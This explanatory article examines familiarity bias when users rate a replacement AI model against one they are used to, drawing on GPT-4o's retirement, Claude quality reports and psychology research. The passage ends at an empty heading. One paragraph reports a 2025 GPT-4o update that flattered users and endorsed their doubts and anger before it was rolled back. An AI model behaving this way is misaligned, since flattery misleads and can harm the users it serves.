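# Familiarity bias when users compare a new AI model with the one they are used to

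## What familiarity bias is and why it matters when a model is replaced

When users rate a new AI model lower than the one they are used to, familiarity bias is the part of the difference that comes from their history with the old model rather than from the new model's own qualities. It becomes a practical problem when a company replaces the language model behind a chatbot (the *incumbent*) with a newer one (the *successor*). Someone who has used the incumbent for months has learned how to phrase requests for it and has got used to the length and tone of its answers. If this person rates the successor lower, it may be worse for them, only unfamiliar, or both.

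The company often has to decide whether to ship the successor, hold it back and fix it, or revert to the incumbent before it knows which explanation for such ratings is right. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this decision again in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), the company plans to retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 in favour of GPT-6.2. Some users objected at once. One wrote that no newer model came close for cybersecurity research, and another disliked GPT-6's "over-summarizations". Answers that summarise too much could annoy anybody, or they could mainly annoy people whose idea of a proper answer came from GPT-5.6. The article points out that OpenAI's history of similar outcries does not make these complaints unfounded, but the complaints alone don't show which explanation is right.

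Few researchers have directly measured this bias in users comparing AI models. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from chat logs, votes on public comparison sites, experiments on other kinds of software, and companies' own accounts of releases that went wrong.

### What each kind of feedback records

When users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they judge it against a standard from memory, and that standard can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and can pick a winner, call a tie or reject both. The study kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged about 17%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. A "both are bad" vote is not the same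 as a thumbs-down, but both are absolute judgments. If thumbs ratings drift the same way, a developer who compares the new model's thumbs-up rate this month with the old model's rate from last spring will see a decline that neither model caused.

Side-by-side votes are more reliable in this respect. In the same Arena data, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend in 2024. But a vote records only which of two answers a person prefers, usually for a single prompt. It doesn't show whether the preferred answer was any good, unless the site lets people reject both, or how well the model would suit the person over a week of work.

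In a randomised A/B test, the company gives the successor to a random group of users, leaves the others with the incumbent, and compares what the two groups do. *Novelty and Primacy*, a Microsoft paper by Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), gives the usual reason for trusting these tests: random assignment spreads outside influences evenly over both groups, so a difference between them must come from the change. That is right, but familiarity bias remains because both groups are equally used to the incumbent and only one has to give up its habits. The test therefore measures the effect of the swap on the company's current users, including their familiarity bias.

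Complaints come only from users who choose to write, so they don't show what share of all users are unhappy. Opt-in polls have the same weakness. In a poll by the magazine Android Authority, more than 60% of about 1,200 voters said Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months, but Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*, a Czech report on the poll, cautioned that these were readers who had chosen to vote. Complaints do provide detail that a thumbs-down doesn't. If a user writes that the model keeps forgetting what it did two steps ago, an engineer knows roughly where to look.

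When a company offers both models, it can also count how many users choose each. OpenAI trains GPT-5's router, which decides how much reasoning a question gets, on when users switch models, as well as on preference rates and measured correctness. Choosing a model takes a little effort, so it is better evidence of preference than a passing click, but defaults strongly influence the choice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from March 2026, when the company lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool, Claude Code. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector for raising the setting, but most users kept the lower default. A usage count alone would have suggested that they were satisfied. The same caution applies to OpenAI's (2026) figure that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day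 shortly before its retirement.

Even combined, in-product signals provide limited evidence of what users prefer. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) argue in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that users have little reason to rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or to vote in a preference test, because they see no result, and that many settle for a good-enough answer.

### The parts of a low rating

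A *genuine regression* is something the new model does worse than the old one, even for people who have used neither. For example, if the new model drops the last rows of a long table and the old one kept them, someone who has never used a chatbot before loses those rows too.

*Habituation* is the change in a user's tastes and ways of prompting that comes from using a model. After a year of long, warm answers, a short one seems curt. Philosophers call a preference formed by what a person has had available an *adaptive preference*. Similarly, a user who learned to write "be brief" in every prompt because the old model was wordy gets overly short answers from a new model that was already brief. There is some evidence that use changes prompting. Zhu and his co-authors studied how people worded their requests, apart from what they asked for, in about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of a public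 site that gave access to OpenAI's models. The wording settled within three to five sessions. When 246 of these users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became varied again. The logs contain no ratings, so they can't show whether users' tastes changed too.

The *label effect* is the change in a rating caused by users knowing, or thinking they know, which model wrote the answer. For example, a user might prefer an unlabeled answer, then find it cold after learning that the new model wrote it. The effect can occur in a *named comparison*, which shows the models' names, but not in a *blind comparison*, where the user does not learn which model wrote which answer.

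A *selection effect* is a difference between established and new users that exists because people who disliked the old model left. For example, if the old model was chatty and the people who hated chattiness cancelled, the remaining users who vote on a terser replacement will tend to prefer chattiness, even though nobody's taste has changed.

*Transition cost* is the time and effort a user spends relearning prompts and workflows after a change of model. The title of TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* quotes an early tester of a redesigned ChatGPT. That was a change of product more than of model, but in both cases the user has to redo earlier work. Users who face a transition cost often also prefer the old model. When OpenAI explained why it had brought GPT-4o back in 2025, it cited paying users who needed more time to move uses such as creative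 ideation and who also preferred the old model's warmth. These problems call for different remedies, since more time helps users make the transition but may not change their preference.

### An accounting in percentage points

Suppose established users see an answer from each model, with the names showing, and have to pick one. Two models that people like equally would get 50% each. The share of established users who choose the successor is then

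share = 50 + Q − S − H − L

with every term in percentage points. Q is the successor's advantage among people who have no history with the incumbent but bring the same tasks. S is the selection effect, H is habituation and L is the label effect. The terms come off one at a time as the comparison moves from newcomers to the people the developer actually hears from. The last two columns of the table hold invented figures.

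| Who compares the answers | Names | Share choosing the successor | Better successor, strong habits | Worse successor, weak habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with no history, same tasks | hidden | 50 + Q | 56 | 44 |
| People like the established users, before any habit formed | hidden | 50 + Q − S | 53 | 44 |
| Established users | hidden | 50 + Q − S − H | 46 | 43 |
| Established users | shown | 50 + Q − S − H − L | 42 | 42 |

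Both invented successors end at 42% in the bottom row, so a developer who has only that row cannot tell them apart. Among newcomers, one is six points ahead, and reverting it would take a better model away from them. The other is six points behind and needs to be fixed.

Familiarity bias is H plus whatever part of L comes from the user's own past with the incumbent. Someone who marks the successor down because of a bad review also adds to L, but that part is not familiarity bias. Familiarity bias excludes S, because selection changes who votes without changing how anyone judges. S is hard to separate from H because nobody can go back and poll the people in the second row.

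The effort of switching models has no separate term. Some of it enters H, when prompts written for the incumbent get poor answers from the successor. The rest, such as an afternoon spent rebuilding a workflow, may not affect a vote. Because Q averages over tasks, a successor with a positive Q can still be worse at some of them. If it is better at most tasks but worse at translating contracts, for example, translators' complaints about it are justified.

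The terms add up exactly if each is defined as the gap between two neighbouring rows, but their sum is only approximate if a developer measures them in separate tests on different people. A label effect measured on newcomers is probably too small for established users, who associate the incumbent's name with a year of conversations. H and L therefore interact. Shares also can't go below 0 or above 100, so the same strength of habit moves fewer votes when nearly everyone already agrees. Sadeghi and colleagues use an additive model of the same general form for their web experiments, with a term for what users learn after a change, and defend it as a first-order approximation to something that may be nonlinear. The same defence applies here as long as the terms are small, but a difference of a point or two between them should not decide a release.

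### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A developer can dismiss reports of a real defect as nostalgia. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how easily such reports can be mistaken for ordinary complaints. Users of Claude, the company's chatbot, began to report worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic found the reports hard to tell from normal feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The investigation found three infrastructure bugs. One of them sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Users who had landed on a bad server tended to stay on it while others noticed nothing, so the reports contradicted each other. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

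It happened again in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to a lower effort setting, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction that limited the length of its answers. At first the company could not reproduce the faults through internal use or its evaluations. By the time it traced them, Fortune (2026) reported, some customers said they had cancelled and others said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic does not mention blaming nostalgia in either episode, and most of these faults arose without a change of model. The temptation to blame nostalgia is surely greater after a replacement, because a company can then attribute any complaint to attachment to the old model. At the launch of GPT-5, users were attached to the old model and the new one also had a real fault. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive,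 Sam Altman, admitted that a broken switching component had made the model seem "way dumber" for part of a day.

The opposite mistake is to undo a good change because it disrupted habits. This takes a better model away from newcomers, who never had those habits, and from established users before they have had time to adjust. Clear examples are hard to find because a developer who reverts stops collecting the evidence, so nobody learns how the same users would have rated the successor two months later. Anthropic's reversal on its effort setting is an ambiguous case. In its own tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic went back to high effort after users objected, and it now calls the change to medium the wrong tradeoff. That may well be correct, but the users who objected had all started from the higher setting, and Anthropic's account includes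 no comparison with people who had not.

Caution about upsetting users can also slow a product's improvement over the longer run. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes years when the Google Docs team seemed to ship about one new feature annually because users hate change. Keeping the old model available alongside the new one makes it easier to improve a product without upsetting users, but it ties up computing power, which is the reason OpenAI gave for retiring GPT-5.6.

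Users' history with the old model can also help the successor, contrary to the assumption so far, because people sometimes enjoy a change for its novelty. H or L is then negative. A related case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations looked good and that the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update, which flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began to roll the update back three days after completing the release, and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update appealed to users more because it was agreeable than because it was new, so the case is only indirect evidence about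 novelty. It also shows a limit of Q, because people who had never used ChatGPT might have liked the flattery just as much, and Q would then have been high and supported the release.

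## Why people come to prefer the model they already use

Psychologists and economists have described several ways in which using or owning a thing makes people favour it. Their founding experiments involved nonsense words, inheritances and coffee mugs, so it is an inference that the same mechanisms apply to chatbots. The mechanisms have different consequences for a change of model. Some should appear even when a comparison hides the models' names, while others should appear only when the user knows which model is which. They may also fade at different speeds.

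### Exposure and ease of reading

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that seeing a thing repeatedly is enough to make a person like it more, so the effect would require neither reward nor ownership. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 82% of the pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. This doesn't show that exposure caused the preference, since people may write more about good things. Zajonc therefore also varied exposure himself, showing participants unfamiliar nonsense words, ideographs and photographs of men's faces 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times each (Simply Psychology, *Mere Exposure Effect*). According to a teaching exercise by the publisher Macmillan, based on the nonsense-word experiment, participants tended to give more positive ratings to words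 they had seen more often.

A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, but users repeatedly see its style of answering. If mere exposure increases liking for a style as it does for faces, long-time users should prefer the old model's answers even when they don't know which model wrote them, and this preference should weaken as they use the new one more. Edge's *The Elegant Robert Zajonc* describes liking as growing with exposure unless the first reaction is negative, and sometimes even then, so a user who found the old model's flattery irritating in the first week may never have come to like it.

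The most widely accepted explanation of familiarity bias is that people process familiar things more easily and mistake that ease for quality. For example, a user who is used to finding the conclusion in the first line will take longer to read a new model's answers if they put it last, and may blame the answers for the extra effort. If this explanation is right, changes in layout and tone should lower users' opinion of a new model more than they warrant, but only until users get used to them.

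Ease of processing may not fully explain why people come to like what they see repeatedly. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments with letters, made-up words and abstract images. Repetition raised liking more when people also rehearsed the items in their heads, which ease does not account for. If the same is true of chatbots, someone who edits a model's drafts every day should grow fonder of its style than someone who skims them, but this is a guess.

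### Keeping what one has

People also tend to stay with whatever is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) gave participants questionnaires about hypothetical decisions. One asked them to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing among several investments. Some participants read that the inheritance was in cash, others that a large part of it was already in one of the investments. More people chose an investment when the money was already there, even though participants were told that the costs of switching were insignificant. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in the health plans of Harvard's staff, where new employees took up newly introduced plans more readily than long-serving colleagues did.

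Status quo bias affects choices more than opinions. When a company offers both models in a menu, the bias should show up as many users never opening the menu. If the company makes the successor the default, the bias starts to favour the successor. It should disappear in a blind comparison, because neither answer is labelled as coming from the user's current model. It therefore counts as part of the label effect, L, in the percentage-point breakdown.

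The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and let the owners sell them to the others. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half of them should have been sold to people who valued them more, but the number sold was always lower. In one experiment, the median owner wanted $5.75 for a mug and the median buyer would pay $2.25.

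The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, which means that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Losing a mug therefore matters more to its owner than gaining it matters to a buyer. Another possible explanation is that owning a thing makes it more attractive, regardless of how its owner feels about losses. Owners had also received a free mug while buyers had to spend their own money, but economists think this difference in wealth was too small to matter much.

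Loss aversion predicts that users will give more weight to what a new model does worse than their current one than to what it does better. Suppose a new model is three units better than the old one in accuracy and two units worse in warmth. For a newcomer, it is one unit better overall. An established user who counts losses double counts the lost warmth as four units, so the new model is one unit worse. They disagree about whether it is an improvement even though they agree about what it does. This disagreement would not arise if the new model were at least as good in every respect, and a user who could keep both models would lose nothing. The analogy with the mug experiments is weakest on ownership. Participants could take their mugs home, but a subscriber only has access to a model, and it is an open question whether months of access feel like possession.

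Some users become attached to a model's persona, the consistent character they perceive in its answers, such as a patient tutor or a teasing friend. They miss that character when they switch models, and a successor's greater accuracy does not make up for its absence. Attachment should be strongest among people who discuss personal matters with the model. It could also outlast enjoyment, much as people stay attached to a television series they no longer enjoy. Research on chatbots provides some experimental evidence for this.

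### How ratings of a chatbot change with use

In at least one large trial, people's ratings of a model rose as they kept using it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship questions with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a model with no memory of earlier sessions, one that received summaries of those sessions, or one that received a profile drawn from a questionnaire. Perceived closeness to the model rose by 0.15 points per session, and perceived competence and usefulness by 0.14 each, so each rose by a little over half a point between the first session and the fifth. The rise was about the same in all three groups, so ratings can improve even when a model doesn't remember its users.

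A successor's ratings have not yet had time to rise this way. A developer who compares ratings from a user's first session with the successor and a much later session with the incumbent could therefore find a gap between two equally good models. It is less clear why the ratings rose. Participants may have grown fonder of the model through exposure, or they may have learned how to get useful answers from it. Their ratings of how appropriate the answers were stayed flat over the five days, so they did not rate everything higher over time.

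Participants in the same trial may have resisted unfamiliar behaviour at first. After the first session, those with either of the personalised models reported taking less of the model's advice than those with the plain one, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. Reported advice-taking then rose faster among participants whose model had the questionnaire profile than among the plain model's users, narrowing the gap. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model feels intrusive when it seems to know a person too soon. Users might react the same way to a successor with a new memory feature in its first days.

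A longer trial found that the effect of exposure depends on the model's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) modified the openly available model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, by varying relationship-seeking, a trait that includes humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

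In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the lead fell to 4 points, because the warm versions lost about 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained about 0.19. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two, and the difference did not change over the month.

Mere exposure predicts that users will come to like both warm and cold models more, but in the trial liking rose only for the cold ones. If the result also holds when people switch models, it is somewhat reassuring for a developer replacing a warm model with a terser one, because users may come to like the terser style within a month. However, each participant used only one version. Someone who moves from a warm model to a cold one can compare the two, which nobody in the trial could do, and might take longer to like the new model or never like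 it.

Attachment rose as enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Reported sadness rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and more steeply for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching loss as much as a deepening bond. Participants' sense of being understood by the model and connected to it fell by 1.70 points a week. Judging by individual trends, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Such a user could sincerely protest a model's retirement and still not prefer its answers in a blind comparison.

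The researchers also ran a single-conversation trial with 1,506 other people, whom they questioned again a month later. At the end of both trials, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds that they did so were about twice as high in the month-long trial, which had twenty conversations, as in the single-conversation trial. A month with a warm version of the model also left people 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than a month with a cold version. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this. The researchers randomised people between the warm and cold versions but not between the two trials, so those who signed up for a month of daily sessions may have differed from the start.

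The subject of the conversations also makes a difference. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Before and after the study, they were asked whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues. The share who said they would rose from 25.4% to 31.9% overall. It rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those with a free choice, but went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned non-personal topics.

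All three groups used ChatGPT every day, so exposure alone can't explain the shift. People became more willing to use an AI for personal matters if they had been free to use it that way. By analogy, a person who confides in the model they already use should become more attached to it than a person who uses it to fix spreadsheets. This is only an analogy, because the question was about AI and humans, not about two AI models, and everyone used ChatGPT throughout. The sample had also shrunk from the 2,539 people who enrolled to the 981 in the analysis, which skews it towards people who were willing to chat with an AI every day.

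Shi and colleagues report a different result that bears on forced replacements. In two shorter experiments, participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a person, and were then randomly assigned to one of the two for a five-minute conversation. Among those who got the AI, people who had asked for it reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than people who had wanted a human. Yet the AI's replies to the two groups did not differ in empathy when graded by a language model. People apparently rated similar replies lower when they had wanted something else. Users whose usual model is withdrawn are in a similar position, since they want one model and get another. However, the researchers did not assign preferences at random, and participants who wanted a human already thought less of AI's emotional support before the conversation. That opinion,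 rather than disappointment, may explain part of the lower rating.

### A familiar companion and a new bot

One study more closely resembles a change of model, because the same people rated a chatbot they knew and one they didn't. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited users of Replika and Character.ai, two AI companion services, and had them rate their own companion on 22 measures. They then asked 110 of these users to talk once a week for four weeks to Study Bot, a plain chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and to rate it on the same measures after each session. By the fourth week, 84 people remained.

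The table shows how many points higher participants rated their own companion than Study Bot on six of the measures. Most of the study's scales had seven points.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Coordination in conversation | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Friend-like rapport | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
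| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Distress at the thought of losing it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Participants rated Study Bot, which was new to them, almost as intelligent as their own companion in the first week and clearly less intelligent in the second. Hwang and colleagues attribute the high initial ratings to a carry-over effect, because people's ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of Study Bot, as if they assumed it had the same qualities. On 16 of the 22 measures, the gap between the two grew significantly in week 2, when participants had their second conversation with Study Bot. Most gaps narrowed after that. If users respond to a successor model the same way, their ratings will be too high on the first day and too low in the second or third session, and a developer who stops measuring at either point will draw the wrong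 conclusion.

Some measures recovered more than others. By week 4, the gaps in intelligence, coordination and attachment were all below a quarter of a point. The gaps in friend-like rapport and relationship intensity had narrowed less and were still above 0.6, and the gap in distress at the thought of losing the chatbot had hardly changed. These results only partly support the idea that people get used to a new style sooner than they form a new bond, because attachment recovered about as much as intelligence did. Based on fitted curves, the researchers expected most of the converging measures to become equal within two to four more sessions. That seems optimistic for a projection from so few points, and nine of the 22 measures still differed significantly in week 4.

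Dropout could also explain the narrowing. A quarter of the participants left between the first session and the last, and if those who disliked Study Bot were more likely to leave, the average gap would have narrowed without anybody changing their mind. The gap is also not a clean measure of familiarity bias, because Study Bot was a generic bot with a few lines of instructions and may have been a worse companion than a dedicated product. To separate familiarity from quality, the researchers would have needed people who knew neither companion. Nobody in the study had to give up a companion, so these figures don't include any effect of a forced loss.

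### People who started with ChatGPT

Survey data seem to show a large advantage for whichever tool a person used first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which users of AI chat tools rated their satisfaction with each tool on a five-point scale. Of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT, the 100 who said it was their first AI tool gave it an average of 4.16, while the 39 who had tried a rival first gave it 2.82. This difference of 1.34 points is larger than the range across the seven tools in the survey, whose averages lay between 2.95 and 3.80.

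Awan and colleagues say the difference is consistent with anchoring or status quo bias, meaning that people judge later tools against their first, but that it can't establish a cause. They surveyed a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach, mainly readers of technology forums on Reddit and members of professional networks. Four out of five used AI daily. People who answer an unpaid survey about AI tools probably have stronger opinions about them than most users do, so the size of the gap may be different among other users.

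Self-selection is a more serious problem, because the people in the sample chose their own first tool. Someone who started with a rival when ChatGPT was the obvious choice may have had a reason, such as disliking ChatGPT's style or having a job that another tool suited better. That reason could lead them to rate ChatGPT lower years later, even if habit had no effect.

People also choose when to stop. The survey asked only about tools that respondents had used in the past six months, so people who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and left long ago are not among the 100. If 200 people start with a tool, and half rate it 5 and half rate it 3, the average is 4.0. If 60 of the less satisfied people then leave, the average rises to 4.4, although no one's opinion has changed. Awan and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it, and they suspect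 this is because less satisfied users had already left. To remove both problems, a researcher would have to randomly assign the model people use first.

Even if the gap were entirely causal, it would concern a product rather than a model. More than half of the people who rated ChatGPT had used it for over 18 months. OpenAI changed the model behind it in that time, most visibly when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The satisfied first-tool users of late 2025 had therefore often formed their habits on an earlier model than the one they were rating. Any loyalty the survey picked up may well be to the name, the interface and the saved conversations.

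### Novelty and the use of several models

The same survey provides evidence against strong attachment to one model. Of 170 respondents with complete answers, 82.4% had used two or more platforms in the past six months and 52.9% had used three or more. Someone who moves between three tools in a week is used to several styles, while most of the mechanisms above assume that a person is used to only one. Such a person also loses less when one model disappears. However, the respondents were keen users, and people who read forums about AI probably try more tools than the average subscriber. People who use several tools can also have a habitual choice for each task, such as always writing code with one and letters with another.

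Some people look for something new. More than half of DeepSeek's users in the survey had used it for less than six months, and its users gave it an average rating of 3.78, the same as ChatGPT's. Awan and colleagues point out that the excitement of discovering a capable free tool may have raised DeepSeek's rating, while ChatGPT's benefits from the departure of its critics. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm models did best in the first session and then declined, which suggests that such excitement can pass quickly. Early ratings of a successor that makes a charming first impression would therefore be too high.

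People may try a new model without coming to prefer it. Among Claude users in the survey, those who used more tools were less satisfied with Claude. Awan and colleagues take this as a possible sign that people were still looking for something better, but the correlation comes from only 45 people and did not appear among ChatGPT or Gemini users. A jump in usage after a launch may reflect little more than curiosity, so developers can't take it as proof that users have stopped favoring the model they were used to.

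### How much of this concerns old and new models

None of these studies randomly assigned people to switch from an older model to its successor and compared their ratings with those of newcomers. The logs of users who went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 cover a real switch but contain no ratings. Researchers have shown directly that people's opinions of chatbots shift over days and weeks of use, and that the shift depends on the model's manner and on what people talk about. The claim that these shifts reduce votes for a successor is an inference. Applying loss aversion, status quo bias and ease of reading to chatbots requires a longer inference, since the evidence for them comes from studies of mugs, investments and nonsense words. The size of H for any actual pair of models is therefore unknown. Its sign is also uncertain, because Kirk and colleagues' participants enjoyed a warm model less as the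 weeks passed but were sadder to part from it.

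## What complaints and usage figures showed when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 is probably the best-documented case of users losing a chatbot model they were used to. Researchers have since classified tens of thousands of public posts about it, and OpenAI has published a figure for how many people still used GPT-4o at the end. All of this is indirect evidence of familiarity bias, because none of the studies compares the people who complained with people who had never used GPT-4o. The case is therefore mostly useful as practice in interpreting feedback.

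### From removal to retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Within hours people protested online, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users as a legacy option within days, and later that month it made GPT-5's tone warmer.

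The dispute intensified again in September, when OpenAI announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. On 27 September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and says that feedback about GPT-4o shaped both that model and GPT-5.2. The company announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

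OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without telling users which version they had, so someone who complained on 8 August had used a different product from someone who complained in late September. For this reason, Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected posts from only the first 48 hours.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend. About 13% expressed instrumental dependence, or relying on the model to get things done. One user, who had given the model a name, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who used GPT-4o in a creative business, said that losing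 it without notice was a serious blow to the business.

The 13% probably overstates how many people were writing about work, because Lai's codebook lists feeling understood and validated under instrumental dependence, and 143 posts expressed that feeling. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were about productivity. The percentages are also shares of posts, not people. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them, with one account posting 79 times.

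Lai also searched the posts for words about losing a choice. Among posts with such words, 27.7% made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Most of the difference comes from 31 posts with strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which demanded rights. Posts expressed grief about equally often whether or not they mentioned losing a choice. The link between these words and demands for rights is only an association, and it is unsurprising, since someone who says a company forced something on them is already close to talking about rights. Still, it suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change.

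Attachment to GPT-4o also varied by language. Of the 150 posts that Naito collected, 78% of the Japanese ones expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones, so a company that read only the English complaints would have seen less of it. Only six posts in either language compared what the two models could do. Naito attributes the difference between languages to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to describe a loss as the end of a relationship, while English-speaking users respond with protest, irony or jokes. That may be right, but the posts came from keyword searches, over 90% of them were from X, and the people who post there in Japanese may differ in other ways from those who post in English.

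### How far opinion moved

A hashtag like #keep4o attracts people who already agree with it, so it can't show whether opinion in general got worse. Discussion forums are somewhat better evidence. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities about AI. They used a language model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative about the AI model they mentioned. Its labels matched the majority view of three human readers on 82% of 150 test posts.

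In the 46 days starting with GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts was 3.5 percentage points lower than in the 46 days before it, and the share of negative posts was 10.3 points higher. Posts about OpenAI had been growing more negative for years, but only by about 0.12 points a week, which would explain less than one point of the rise. The figures cover posts that name exactly one OpenAI model, whether or not that model is GPT-5. A post that praised GPT-4o without naming GPT-5 may therefore count as positive, so the figures may understate the negative reaction to GPT-5.

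Julian De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard found a shift of similar size with shorter windows. According to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, they analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to ChatGPT and to the companion app Replika, covering the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The share of negative posts in the ChatGPT communities rose from 20% to 33% after GPT-5 arrived. In the Replika communities, it rose from 13% to 38% after the company abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023.

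Some of the damage to OpenAI's reputation on Reddit was temporary. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that after GPT-5.1 came out, positive posts rose by 3.1 points and negative posts fell by 4.3, less than half of their earlier rise. Part of this recovery may have come from the argument over model switching dying down, rather than from the new model or people getting used to the change. The comparison period, the 46 days before GPT-5.1's release on 12 November, began on 27 September, the day Turley confirmed mid-chat model switching. Complaints about limitations and censorship fell more than any other theme after the release, by 10.6 points.

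### A release that users welcomed

Opinion doesn't get worse after every release, as we would expect if people disliked every new model for being new. Rahimzadeh and colleagues tested 35 releases and found that the share of negative posts fell significantly after eight and rose significantly after six. For example, they found that after Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, positive posts about the company's models rose by 5.3 points and negative ones fell by 10.5, almost the reverse of what happened with GPT-5.

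This rules out a uniform bias towards incumbents strong enough to determine how Reddit users receive a release, but not a weaker one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that habit lowers satisfaction with every new model by four points, and that one model is good enough to raise it by ten. Its users will seem six points happier, and the result won't reveal the effect of habit. In the percentage-point accounting, Claude 4 shows that a large Q can outweigh H and L, but not how large H and L are.

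The people who changed their minds may also not have been those used to the old Claude. Posts rose from 1,058 in the 55 days before the release to 3,128 in the 55 days after it, and many of the additional writers may have been newcomers who weren't used to the old model. Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public at the same time, and some of the praise was for this new product. In samples of posts from the themes that changed most, mentions of it rose from 13 in 100 before the release to 64 in 100 after. Opinion had also been poor before the release, because of complaints about unreliable behaviour and the price of a new subscription, so it had room to improve.

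The difference in how users responded to GPT-5 and Claude 4 fits the idea that habit matters more to people who use a model for company than to people who use it for programming. Other explanations fit equally well, including the simple one that OpenAI removed a model and Anthropic released a tool people wanted.

### Causes that arrived together

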